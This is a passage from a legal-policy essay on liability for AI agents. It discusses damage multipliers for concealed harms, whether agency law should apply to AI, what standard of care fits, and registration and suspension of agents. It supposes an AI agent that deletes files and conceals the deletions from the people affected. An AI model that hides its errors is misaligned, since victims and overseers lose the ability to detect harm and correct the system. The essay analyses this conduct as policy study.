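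The agent's own intent can also justify a larger payment, for a reason unrelated to blame. In 1998 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if a wrongdoer sometimes escapes detection, damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. An agent that hides its errors makes detection less likely. Suppose victims discover only one in five of the ten concealed deletions. The developer then pays for two, at a cost of $100,000, and won't spend $300,000 on the fix. Damages for a concealed deletion should be

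$50,000 / 0.2 = $250,000.

The developer would then pay $500,000 a year and fix the agent. Careless deletions that leave an obvious gap in the files need no such increase. Because California wouldn't award punitive damages for the agent's malice alone, the legislature would have to enact the multiplier, as Congress did when it tripled damages for price-fixing. Courts would also need an estimate of how many concealed acts go undiscovered, which the developer could help supply by rerunning past jobs.

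### Whether the agent belongs in the rule at all

Ayres and Balkin would have the law judge only the people and companies behind an AI system. *AI Agents are not ready* supports them with two objections to treating AI systems as legal agents. It argues that liability can't deter an AI system, and that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an AI system's behaviour. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also advises against applying agency law directly. It proposes using the law's rules for human agents as a list of harms that AI agents should avoid and goals they should meet.

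The point about deterrence doesn't defeat a vicarious rule, because the rule is meant to deter whoever pays. The rule also doesn't let people off, because the agent's wrong is only a condition for making a person or company pay, and the victim can still sue a careless developer directly as long as legislators avoid Rhode Island's absolute defences. The problem of several principals is harder, and a statute has to solve it by naming who pays, as the two bills do.

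A stronger objection is that human conduct can be the wrong standard. An agent may be able to check a million files overnight, which no clerk could do. If the law requires only that the agent be as careful as a clerk, its developer has no reason to make it more careful. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests holding an agent built for a particular field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent working in it. A court could go further and ask what a good AI agent would have done, but it would then need the kind of technical evidence that the comparison with a clerk was meant to avoid.

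All of these rules require someone to pay. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, argues that companies, temples and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that role. If an unknown person downloads a model and leaves it running, a court can find that the agent behaved like a thief and still have no one to order to pay. Rajagopalan's remedy, which borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars, includes registering and identifying agents, requiring proof that someone can pay for the harm they do, and giving authorities the means to suspend them.
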